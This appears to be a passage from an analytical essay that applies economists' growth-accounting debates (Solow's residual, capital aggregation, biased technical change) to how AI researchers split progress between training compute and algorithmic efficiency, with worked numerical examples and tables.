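Felipe and McCombie go further, arguing that Solow's large residual should not have surprised anyone. If income shares and the profit rate are constant, the residual equals labour's share times the growth of output per worker. With a labour share of 0.70 to 0.75, it accounts for about three quarters of that growth. Solow's data do not quite fit this explanation, because the profit rate was not constant. Output per hour doubled between 1909 and 1949, while his figures imply that capital per hour rose by less than half. Since capital's share hardly changed, the profit rate must have risen by about 40 per cent or more. The identity still holds, but it did not by itself determine the size of the residual.

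Temple (2010), in *Aggregate production functions, growth economics, and the part-time tyranny of the identity*, accepts that the problem is genuine and deserves to be better known, but thinks that Felipe and McCombie have sometimes exaggerated its scope. That seems fair, because although the identity means that a good fit to money values is not evidence for a production function, technology may still have improved. Better technology is one thing that would let wages rise without a fall in profits.

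### Is C = A·T an identity too?

The equation for algorithmic progress, in which effective compute C equals efficiency A times training compute T, also holds for any data. The table lists three imaginary models with randomly chosen errors, with C calculated from a scaling exponent of 0.1.

| Model | Compute (T) | Error | Effective compute (C) | Efficiency (A = C/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
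| Second | 10 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Third | 100 | 0.90 | 2.87 | 0.029 |

C = A·T fits these models perfectly because A is defined as whatever value makes it fit. By this calculation, algorithms became about 60 times worse and then nearly twice as good. The equation can therefore never be evidence that compute or algorithms caused anything, and in that respect the criticism of Solow applies to it too.

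The scaling law is a different kind of claim because it can be false. If the three models shared the same algorithms and data, the second model would refute the law, since its error rose when its compute grew tenfold. No bookkeeping rule ties a model's error to the number of operations used to train it. The law also does not use money values, which caused the trouble in the simulations.

The scaling law also has support from controlled experiments, which economists cannot run on a national economy. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) report that the published exponents for most models are between about 0.05 and 0.15. If compute had no effect, the exponents would be zero.

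These experiments show what more compute does for one set of methods, so they do not test A, which compares one year's methods with another's. Independent evidence on A comes from training models with old and new methods on the same data and with the same compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a small scale. If the result disagreed with the residual, the residual would have to be revised.

A regression on published models from many developers is weaker evidence than either experiment, because developers choose their own compute. A good fit would still be some evidence, because no identity guarantees it.

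### Three ways to add up computing

Researchers who want a total for a whole company or country generally use one of three measures.

| Total | How to calculate it | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | Count every addition and multiplication | Precision, memory speed, links between chips |
| H100-equivalents | Weight each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100 | Memory speed, links between chips, and all number formats except the one used for the weights |
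| Deflated dollars | Divide spending by the price of a given amount of computing speed | Anything the price index leaves out, and changes in sellers' profit margins |

A raw FLOP count is a suitable measure of compute for a single training run if all the arithmetic uses the same number format. If half the operations in one run use 8-bit numbers and all the operations in another use 16-bit numbers, the same FLOP count does not represent the same amount of work in both runs.

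A chip's weight in H100-equivalents depends on the number format used for training. Consider an older chip that does 16-bit arithmetic at 0.3 of an H100's speed and has no circuits for 8-bit training. It counts as 0.3 of an H100 for a developer who trains in 16 bits, but only 0.15 for one who trains in 8 bits, because the H100 runs twice as fast in 8 bits. If a company with 10,000 of these chips buys 10,000 H100s, its total rises 4.3-fold with the 16-bit weight, from 3,000 to 13,000 H100-equivalents, and 7.7-fold with the 8-bit weight, from 1,500 to 11,500.

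Memory speed causes a similar problem. During training a chip does arithmetic and fetches numbers from memory at the same time, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic three times as fast as an old one but fetches numbers only 1.5 times as fast. If each step of a job takes the old chip 6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 3 of fetching, the new chip needs 2 of each, so it is three times as fast. If each step takes the old chip 6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 6 of fetching, the new chip needs 2 and 4, so it is only 1.5 times as fast. The number of old chips that the new one can replace therefore depends on the job, which violates Fisher's condition.

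Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, warn that FLOP counts probably understate how much chips have improved, because newer chips also have more memory and faster connections. That is true when memory or connections limited the older chips and have improved faster than arithmetic. In the example above, they improved more slowly, so a FLOP count overstates the gain on the second job.

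Links between chips matter most for large training runs. Ten thousand chips in one building with fast connections can train a single model, while the same chips scattered among a thousand offices would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another, even though their total in FLOP per second or H100-equivalents is the same.

Spending can capture some of the differences between chips, since buyers pay more for better memory and connections. But prices also rise when chips are scarce and fall when competition cuts a manufacturer's margin, even if the chips don't change. Dividing spending by the price of a FLOP per second loses the information about memory, because that price covers only arithmetic.

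Measuring capital in money also brings back a mild form of Robinson's problem, because the measured growth of capital depends on the rate of return. Suppose a data centre has $100 million of chips, which lose 25 per cent of their value a year, and a $100 million building, which loses 3 per cent. The chips must earn $30 million a year and the building $8 million if the return is 5 per cent, or $40 million and $18 million if it is 15 per cent. The chips' weight, which is their share of these earnings, is 79 per cent at the lower return and 69 per cent at the higher one. If the quantity of chips doubles in a year and that of buildings grows by 20 per cent, computing capital grows by 83 per cent at the lower return and 75 per cent at the higher one.

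### A stock of computing capital

Douglas and Verstyuk built a long series for the computing power that Americans own, and they make the comparison with economics themselves. They divided each year's official figure for investment in computers by the price of one FLOP per second, which converts dollars into speed. They then added up the years with the method statisticians use for other capital:

stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + (1 − δ/2) × new investment

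Here δ is the yearly rate of depreciation, and new machines lose only half a year's depreciation in their first year because firms buy them throughout the year. If δ is 0.3, the stock is 100 and new investment is 60, the next year's stock is 70 + 51 = 121. They argue that physical units are easier to defend than the usual money totals, and most of the growth in their series comes from the fall in the price of computing.

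They put this stock into a production function for AI research, with the number of computer scientists and systems analysts as labour. They set the elasticity of computing capital at 0.20, based on the share of income in the American research and development industry that does not go to employees. With that elasticity, if the stock doubles every two years, output doubles every ten years before any growth in labour. AI papers and patents did double about every ten years, but benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years on their index.

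The output here is not a money value, so the accounting identity does not guarantee a good fit, but series that grow smoothly for decades tend to fit one another anyway. The model also rules out a trend in research productivity, because it treats A as varying around a constant level. A good fit therefore cannot show how much of the progress came from better algorithms.

The stock covers all computers, including those in shops and offices, so using it to measure AI research compute assumes that AI research always used the same fraction of them. Douglas and Verstyuk doubt this themselves, because Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. The depreciation rate may also be unsuitable. It is based on what computers are worth, but a five-year-old computer usually does as many operations a second as when it was new. If the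 rate includes loss of value through obsolescence, the series leaves out computing speed that still exists.

### An output total that includes assumed progress

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada estimated how much computing the American AI industry does and how much it produces. They converted data centres' electricity use into hours of work for each type of chip, then multiplied those hours by rental prices.

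| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute, $ billion | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Compute, million H100-equivalents | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 |
| Growth in spending | – | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in compute | – | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Compute grew faster than spending, so the cost of an H100-equivalent fell by about 40 per cent over the two years. Korinek and McKelvey held the rental price of each type of chip constant, so the whole fall comes from the move to newer chips. If the rent on older chips also fell, actual spending grew more slowly than the table shows.

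Output has two parts, the models that companies train and the answers that trained models give, and each is assumed to use half the compute. Growth in training output is calculated by multiplying the growth in compute by the rate of algorithmic progress from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models. In 2024, compute grew 3.1-fold and the assumed progress was about 2.8-fold, which gives 8.8-fold growth in output. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied 48 per cent of that growth, but this share follows from the assumed rate of progress and is not new evidence of how fast algorithms improved.

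For answers, they used the lowest price at which customers could buy a given level of benchmark performance. That price fell by 97 per cent a year per token, or 35-fold. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price per answer fell 16-fold. Combined with a 145 per cent rise in spending, this gives 39-fold growth in output. Growth in compute accounts for 3.1-fold of this, leaving a remainder of about 12.5-fold. The remainder includes better algorithms, small models trained on the answers of larger ones, and any cut in sellers' margins, because the calculation assumes that margins stayed the same. The authors also acknowledge that nobody knows how closely benchmark scores follow economic value.

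The headline growth of over 2,000 per cent matches a simple average of the two parts, 39-fold and 8.8-fold. It hardly depends on the assumed algorithmic progress in training, without which the average would still be 21-fold, or 2,000 per cent growth. The method of averaging matters much more. A Fisher index, used elsewhere in the paper, gives only 18.5-fold, or about 1,750 per cent growth, and would give 11-fold without the assumed progress. This is the index number problem that Abramovitz met, but much larger because the two parts grow at such different rates.

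### What carries over to compute

Robinson thought that labour and land had natural units and capital did not. Felipe and McCombie reply that labour only seems to have a natural unit, since an hour of Robinson's work was not equal to an hour of Queen Elizabeth II's or Britney Spears's. Compute is more like labour than capital in this respect. Anyone can count operations without knowing a price or an interest rate, but the count doesn't show differences in what each operation achieves.

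Economists use wages as weights to correct for such differences between workers. AI researchers could weight chips without prices by running the same training job on each type and comparing how long each takes to reach a fixed loss. These weights would hold only for that job and others like it.

Reswitching does not affect a count of operations. It arises from interest on costs incurred at different times, and the number of operations in a training run is the same at any interest rate. Fisher's conditions still apply, because a total of unlike chips is reliable only if the chips' relative worth is the same in every use.

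Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on whether compute is totalled for a country or for a training run. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, American compute grew about 3.1-fold a year, while the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold. Suppose the effective compute of the best models grows 13.5-fold in a year. Dividing by the growth of their own training compute gives threefold algorithmic progress, while dividing by the national figure gives 4.3-fold for the same algorithms.

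## What happens to the split when an algorithm works better at larger scale?

Researchers get A by dividing effective compute by whichever compute total they choose, and they treat A as a single number for each date. This assumes that algorithmic progress is neutral, meaning that it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On a graph of error against compute with logarithmic axes, neutral progress shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. If a new algorithm also makes the line steeper, its advantage grows as compute increases, and the usual calculation credits that growth to algorithms.

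### A gain that grows without a new invention

Suppose an old and a new method follow scaling laws with different exponents, where T is training compute:

old method: error = a₀·T^(−α₀)

new method: error = a₁·T^(−α₁)

Someone trains a model by the old method with compute T. The new method reaches the same error with some other amount, T′, for which a₁·T′^(−α₁) = a₀·T^(−α₀). Solving for T′ gives

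T′ = (a₁/a₀)^(1/α₁) × T^(α₀/α₁)

The compute-equivalent gain is T divided by T′:

gain = (a₀/a₁)^(1/α₁) × T^(1 − α₀/α₁)

If α₁ and α₀ are equal, the power of T is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If α₁ is larger than α₀, the gain rises with T, even though neither method has changed.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent design that transformers displaced. The power of T is then 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

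This formula starts from a model trained by the old method, so it describes catch-up progress. The formula for frontier progress starts from a model trained by the new method and compares its compute with what the old method would have needed to match it. This gain is proportional to T^(α₁/α₀ − 1). With the same values of α₁ and α₀, the exponent is 0.39, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.4.

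Suppose that developers adopt the transformer and then make no further algorithmic improvements for ten years, while their compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Effective compute, measured as the compute an LSTM would need for the same performance, grows 8.1-fold a year. Dividing by 4.5 leaves algorithmic progress of 1.8-fold a year, or 28 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms' share in this case is 1 − α₀/α₁, however fast compute grows.

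### What the experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain estimated in the 2024 study of language models. They began with ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with its predecessor. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer formula inside the layers gave a 1.17-fold gain, a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold, and a better position for the step that rescales numbers between layers gave 1.87-fold. The Adam family of training rules gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5 per cent difference.

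These gains did not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components together, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, rather than the 3.55-fold implied by the separate estimates. They suspect that an old component does more harm in a design built around new ones than it did alongside other old components. Adding the logarithms of separately measured gains, as growth accounting does, would therefore overstate the total.

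At the smallest scales, switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6. Gundlach and colleagues contrast this with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. However, the median gain that Ho and colleagues published for transformers over a mixture of earlier designs was 7.2-fold, much closer to the new result. Based on other papers, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that inventions they did not test add less than another factor of 10. The total gain at small scale is therefore under 100-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

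One experiment trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes. To match an LSTM that reached a loss of 5.3, a transformer needed about a sixth of the compute. At a loss of 4.4, which takes a larger run, it needed one twenty-sixth. Improvements made to transformers after 2017 hardly changed the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer. The choice between Adam and plain gradient descent also made little difference to the exponent. On this evidence, very few inventions produced scale bias.

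The other large scale-dependent change was Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data, often called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments to measure its effect. They assumed Hoffmann's scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the earlier rule of Kaplan and colleagues. The waste is 2.6-fold at 10^16 FLOP, 1.2-fold at 10^20, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7.3-fold at 10^23. The two rules give nearly the same advice around 10^20 FLOP and diverge at larger scales, so the correction would have saved little compute when Kaplan's team published but a good deal a few years later.

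In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues find that all the changes together account for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. The switch to transformers and the change of scaling rule supply 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version gave 6,930-fold and 89 per cent, and part of the current text still uses those figures. On a logarithmic scale, the 3,360-fold gain is 81 per cent of the 22,000-fold gain, but this somewhat overstates the share covered because the first figure spans eleven years and the second nine.

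The transformer's share of the credit differs greatly between the two approaches. Ho and colleagues treated its gain as a constant and found that it made up about 20 per cent of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues, whose calculation runs to 2025, credit the switch from LSTMs to early transformers with 846-fold of a total 21,400-fold gain, or 68 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also noticed that progress did not clearly slow after the transformer appeared. If the transformer had brought only a one-time gain, we would expect a burst of progress around 2017 and a slower trend afterwards. An advantage that grows with compute would sustain the trend, but so would a steady supply of later inventions. We can't distinguish these explanations from the trend alone.

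### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the transformer runs at most about 10^18, while the claim concerns models trained with 10^22 or 10^23. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI called this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold given earlier for the 2023 total assumes that the curve keeps its measured position at 10^16 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the exponent and let the whole curve move with it, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. This second test is unfair to their estimate, because it also moves the curve away from losses they measured. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

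A straight-line trend fitted to small models may not hold for larger ones. Kaplan's rule was extrapolated this way, and one of the two large gains in the calculation exists because that extrapolation failed.

The slope of the LSTM's line matters as much as the transformer's, but it is less certain. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, about as much as one might hope for from a new invention. Gundlach and colleagues also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse at every size. Better settings have greatly narrowed such a gap before. Researchers long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made the difference very small.

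A factor of 6.5 out of the 22,000 is still unexplained. The experiments left out improvements in data, and the factor of up to 10 between web datasets could fill that gap alone. Better data might also change the slope, since in some theoretical work, choosing the right examples makes error fall much faster than a power law. Ho's review concludes that better data and scale dependence both matter, but that neither explanation fully fits the evidence. Scale dependence especially struggles to explain the year before the review, because models improved without much growth in training compute, and a scale-dependent algorithm's advantage grows only when compute does.

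An algorithm can also be biased towards small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps small runs, but that the benefit shrinks with scale until a large enough run does better with no filtering. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably biased towards large scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reward it. Nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale, and a large part of recent progress has come from it.

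### The rate depends on the reference

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network. The series' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs. It doesn't grow at all when measured against dense transformers, which use the whole network for every piece of text, because its advantage over them is always a factor of 2.

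Both rates are correct for the same models. A high rate against LSTMs means the gap with an abandoned design is widening. Developers who already use dense transformers get a one-time twofold saving from the change.

The zero may be wrong. The factor of 2 assumed for mixtures of experts came from a reading of other papers, and Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of about 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other about 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates are far apart, but if either study is right that the gain grows with compute, the series improves against dense transformers too.

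When an algorithm works better at larger scale, catch-up and frontier progress differ. The fitted curves imply that a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, using about 1/365 as much compute. By the same curves, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The two factors would be equal if progress were neutral, but here they differ about tenfold, though both are extrapolations.

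For a laboratory that cannot buy more compute, the relevant rate of efficiency gains is the one at a fixed scale. Using figures from the earlier version of the paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it actually did, to a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and most of the 155-fold gain comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

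Algorithms account for a larger share of progress when their gains are measured at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings of Gundlach and colleagues as algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so algorithms supply 21 per cent of the growth in effective compute at the lower rate and 38 per cent at the higher one.

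### A different route to the same model

Hulten points out that biased technical change makes a Divisia productivity index depend on the path an economy takes. A Divisia index adds up growth rates moment by moment, using each moment's weights. Solow approximated one by updating income shares every year.

A developer starts with an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP and ends with a transformer trained with 10^22. On the fitted curves, reducible error falls from about 3.36 to 0.78, a factor of 4.3. At each step, compute gets credit according to the exponent of the method in use at the time, and algorithms get the rest.

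| Route | Compute | Algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change method first, then add compute | 3.6× | 1.2× | 12% |
| Add compute first, then change method | 2.5× | 1.7× | 37% |

The developer ends up with the same model whether it switches algorithms before or after scaling up compute. If it switches before, algorithms get a small share because the old and new algorithms perform similarly at small scale, and all the later widening of the gap between them counts as compute.

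Suppose the developer scales up with LSTMs, switches to transformers at 10^22 FLOP, scales back down to 10^16 FLOP and returns to LSTMs. The index of algorithmic quality rises by a factor of 1.72 at the switch to transformers but falls by a factor of only 1.20 at the switch back. An index that began at 100 therefore ends at 143, even though the developer has returned to its original method and compute.

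If a researcher measures everything against a fixed reference, such as the LSTM, the split depends on the reference but not on the route. A Divisia index needs no fixed reference, but its split depends on the route. Both problems disappear only when progress is neutral.

### When compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme form of scale bias, in which capability is

C = min(A, T)·T

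The expression min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. A is the true state of algorithms, which nobody observes directly. If A is below T, then C = A·T as usual, and better algorithms raise capability in proportion. If A is above T, then C = T², and algorithms are good enough for runs larger than developers can afford. The table shows a case where A stays above T throughout.

| Year | Compute (T) | True algorithms (A) | Capability (C) | Measured algorithms (C/T) |
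|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 400 | 256 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 800 | 256 | 16 |

Between year 1 and year 3, capability grows 256-fold, or eight doublings. Compute accounts for four of them, and a researcher who calculates C/T attributes the other four to algorithms, so half the logarithmic growth appears as algorithmic progress. In year 4, compute stays the same and capability stops growing, even though the true quality of algorithms has doubled again. The last column has the same values as the compute column in every year.

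From the first three years, a researcher would probably predict that capability would keep growing fourfold a year without more compute. That prediction matters because one of the main uses of the residual is to forecast what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues use the same number, 6.5, for the effect of better algorithms on capability and for the effect of more compute, because A and T enter C = A·T symmetrically. They acknowledge that scale bias would break the symmetry. In the table, a 1 per cent rise in compute raises capability by 2 per cent, while a 1 per cent rise in A has no effect.

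Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that C = A·T is wrong. That seems too strong for experiments on small models, although the evidence favours some bias towards larger scale. The experiments also count against the extreme formula, which allows no gain in tiny runs once algorithms are ahead of compute, because transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 even in those runs. The truth is probably between the two equations. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, in which case a long freeze in compute might lead them to other methods.

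### What published models cannot identify

Controlled experiments are necessary here because historical data alone cannot settle the matter. Economists met this limit when they tried to measure biased technical change together with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily firms can replace one input with another and is zero for inputs that work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) established that time series cannot separate the bias from the elasticity unless the economist assumes something about the form of the technology.

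Each year's data give one point on the production function, and relative prices give its slope there. To learn how the function curves, an economist needs two points on the same function, but technical change may have moved it by the next year. A change in the slope could therefore come from the function's curvature or from technical change.

Suppose output per hour and capital per hour both grow by 3 per cent a year, and capital's share of income stays at 0.3. One economist assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 and neutral technical progress. Capital then contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points of growth, and technical progress contributes the other 2.1. Another economist assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and progress that only makes workers more effective, by 3 per cent a year. Effective labour then grows as fast as capital, so the income shares stay constant, and technical progress again contributes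 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. Both sets of assumptions fit the data on output, inputs and income shares in every year.

The two accounts give different predictions if capital per hour stops growing. Under the first, output per hour keeps rising by 2.1 per cent a year. Under the second, growth starts at 2.1 per cent but falls to about 1 per cent after fifty years, because effective labour becomes plentiful and capital becomes the bottleneck. Historical data in which capital never stopped growing cannot be used to tell which will happen. The extreme formula of Cunningham and colleagues raises the same question about compute, though they do not make the comparison with the 1978 theorem.

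Economists have found ways around the theorem by making more assumptions. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* used simulated data, where the true answer is known, and found that estimation works under certain conditions. It works better when the production function is fitted jointly with the equations that describe how firms respond to prices. But León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) showed that assuming the wrong form of technical progress can substantially bias estimates of both the elasticity and TFP growth.

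AI researchers have no such prices for capability or algorithms, so they have to rely on models, dates and compute. In a record of each year's best model, compute might grow 4.5-fold a year while the reducible error falls by 13 per cent a year. An exponent of 0.093 with no algorithmic progress would explain this, but so would an exponent of 0.067 with neutral progress of 1.8-fold a year, or an exponent that rises over time. Depending on the explanation, algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute could be anything from zero to 28 per cent or more.

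Large collections of published models contain more information than this, because developers train small and large models in the same year. If every developer had equally good methods at any given time, the models from one year would trace that year's scaling law, and a researcher could see whether the line got steeper from year to year. But Whitfill's objection about selection applies here too. If the best laboratories also train the largest models, the line for a given year is steeper than any one laboratory's scaling law, and a change in who trains large models looks like a change in the exponent.

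Most studies avoid the question by assuming a functional form. Ho and colleagues kept the exponents on parameters and data constant from 2012 to 2023, so they could not have detected a steeper scaling law. Ho's review says that statistical models of this kind tend to assume that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, and that there is too little good data to reveal such dependence by the simpler method of plotting compute over time at a fixed capability.

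The 2024 study also has a small version of the economists' problem, because its formula has separate rates of progress for parameters and data. According to Ho's review, the fit attributed most of the gain to data, but with very wide margins of error, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to parameters. The estimate of total compute saved was much more stable. Cunningham and colleagues note that a bias towards data would imply that a shortage of text need not hold AI back, so a forecast about data would depend on the split between data and parameters, which is less reliable than the total.

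The theorem does not apply to a controlled experiment, because the researcher keeps the method fixed while changing the compute. Extending the LSTM runs a thousandfold, to 10^20 FLOP, would test the claim much better than the existing runs do. The fitted curves predict that a transformer needs about 1/94 of the LSTM's compute at this scale, against 1/14 at 10^17. If the true advantage had levelled off, the measured ratio would be much closer to 1/14. One run of 10^20 FLOP would take an H100 about 28 hours at its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. An LSTM would run far below that speed, and the researchers would need many runs to find good settings, but the cost would still be small compared with that of training a commercial model.

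## If compute helps to find better algorithms, which gets the credit?

A controlled experiment can show how much compute a new method saves, but not how much compute its inventors used to find it. Growth accounting likewise divides growth between inputs and productivity without showing what made them grow. Finding the cause requires knowing what would have happened if an input had grown more slowly, including any effect on the other inputs and on productivity. That analysis can give very different shares from growth accounting, even with the same data.

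### Capital that productivity pays for

Suppose output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 1.8 per cent a year, and capital earns a third of income. Economists call this a steady growth path because the ratio of capital to output stays constant. Solow's method credits capital with a third of the growth, or 0.6 percentage points, and leaves a residual of 1.2 points.

But capital may have grown only because productivity did. In the standard theory of growth, people invest a steady fraction of output, and each additional machine per worker adds less output than the last. If productivity stopped rising, new investment would eventually only replace machines that wore out. Capital per worker would stop growing, and all 1.8 points would disappear.

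In *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics* (1997), Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare therefore rearranged the production function so that capital enters as a ratio to output. With a capital share of one third, output per worker is

y = A^(3/2) × (K/Y)^(1/2)

so that

growth of y = 1.5 × growth of A + 0.5 × growth of K/Y

On the steady path, the capital-output ratio K/Y is constant, and productivity accounts for all of the growth, 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 points. Capital gets credit only if it grows faster than output. Similarly, Greenwood and colleagues (1997) credited better equipment with the purchases it encouraged.

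Solow's one third still has a causal meaning. If a government had held capital per worker constant while productivity kept rising, output per worker would have grown by 1.2 per cent, a third less than it did. Without productivity growth, output per worker would not have grown at all. The two losses add up to 133 per cent of the growth because some of it depended on both capital and productivity growth.

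In *Notes on Growth Accounting*, Barro works through a model in which firms make output from many kinds of intermediate goods, using the same quantity of each, and inventors improve technology by adding new kinds. If the number of kinds rises by 1.8 per cent and nothing else changes, both the total quantity of these goods that firms buy and their output rise by 1.8 per cent. If one third of income goes to these goods, an accountant credits 0.6 percentage points of growth to inputs and 1.2 to the residual, although invention caused all of it.

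The error can also go the other way. Barro describes a model by Paul Romer, based on earlier work by Kenneth Arrow, in which firms learn to produce more efficiently by investing, and what one firm learns spreads at once to the others. Capital then adds more to output than its owners earn. Suppose capital's share of income is 0.3, its true elasticity is 0.4 and the capital stock grows by 4 per cent a year. The residual then includes 0.4 percentage points of annual growth that came from investment. The extra effect cannot be measured from income shares, and estimating it by regression runs into the simultaneity problem described earlier.

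Better algorithms may attract the money that buys compute, just as higher productivity attracts investment. Compute may also help researchers find better algorithms, just as firms learn to produce more efficiently by investing.

### Inputs that need each other

Richard Nelson argued in 1973 that shares of growth lose their meaning when inputs are complements, so that each is worth more when there is more of the other. For example, a haulage firm might go from ten lorries and ten drivers to twenty of each and double its deliveries. Deliveries would not have risen without the new lorries or without the new drivers, so either could be credited with all the growth. If drivers' wages are 70 per cent of the firm's income, Solow's method credits the drivers with 70 per cent of the growth. That describes how the firm divides its income, but not what would have happened if it had bought only lorries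 or hired only drivers.

When two inputs each grow by a few per cent, their joint effect is tiny, so it matters little which input gets the credit for it. It matters much more in AI, where compute and algorithms can both improve severalfold in a year. Taking logarithms removes the joint effect if algorithms simply multiply the effect of compute, but not if one is of little use without the other.

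In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model American production as many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of output from one limits the whole economy. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. The switch saves nothing at that moment, so by one definition automation contributes zero to TFP growth. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

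Jones and Tonetti compare this question to asking how much growth comes from the entry of new firms such as Apple and Google. The answer is very little if entry includes only a firm's first year, but nearly all of it if entry includes everything that firms founded since 1900 went on to do.

They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, while machines and people improved at their actual rates. TFP in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. By their estimate, freezing automation would have lowered this by at least 1.5 points a year, or 134 per cent of actual growth. The loss exceeds the total because they estimate that the other sources of growth, including improvement in people's own productivity, lowered TFP on balance. By 2023 capital would have earned at most 0.4 per cent of income instead of 42 per cent. Machines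 would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but people's slow improvement at the other tasks would have held back growth.

The figures of zero and 134 per cent come from the same model and the same history. The 134 per cent figure is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what fraction of tasks machines did in each decade. They call the paper very preliminary and expect its numbers to change. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the loss falls to 45 per cent of TFP growth. If tasks can replace one another more easily than Jones and Tonetti assumed, the loss rises to 284 per cent.

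They also assumed that freezing automation would not change how fast machines improved at tasks that were already automated. They acknowledge that researchers would presumably have worked on different things if automation had been frozen.

### The compute that experiments use

Developers use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of their products. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. Experiments used the other 90 per cent, if they include all training that did not directly produce a public model. In 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, found that final runs used a similarly small share at several Chinese companies.

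These figures do not show that 90 per cent of the compute went into finding better algorithms. Some of it presumably trained models that the companies never released, or was used to redo failed runs. Outsiders do not know how the companies divide this compute among these uses.

Counting experimental compute as an input would not necessarily change measured algorithmic progress. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute for its final training run and 90 for experiments, and a year later uses 45 and 405. Compute for the final run and total compute have both grown 4.5-fold, so the residual is the same whichever growth rate a researcher subtracts. It would differ only if the share of compute used for experiments changed. The accounts can therefore look complete even when compute produced much of the measured algorithmic progress.

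A researcher could instead divide algorithmic progress between its inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures for a rough estimate. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Each year, staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If staff grew 2.5-fold and experiment compute 3.3-fold, compute accounted for 72 per cent of the growth in research effort.

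In an earlier example, training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so compute accounted for 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 42 per cent. If 72 per cent of the algorithms' share is credited to the compute used in experiments, compute's share rises from 58 to 88 per cent.

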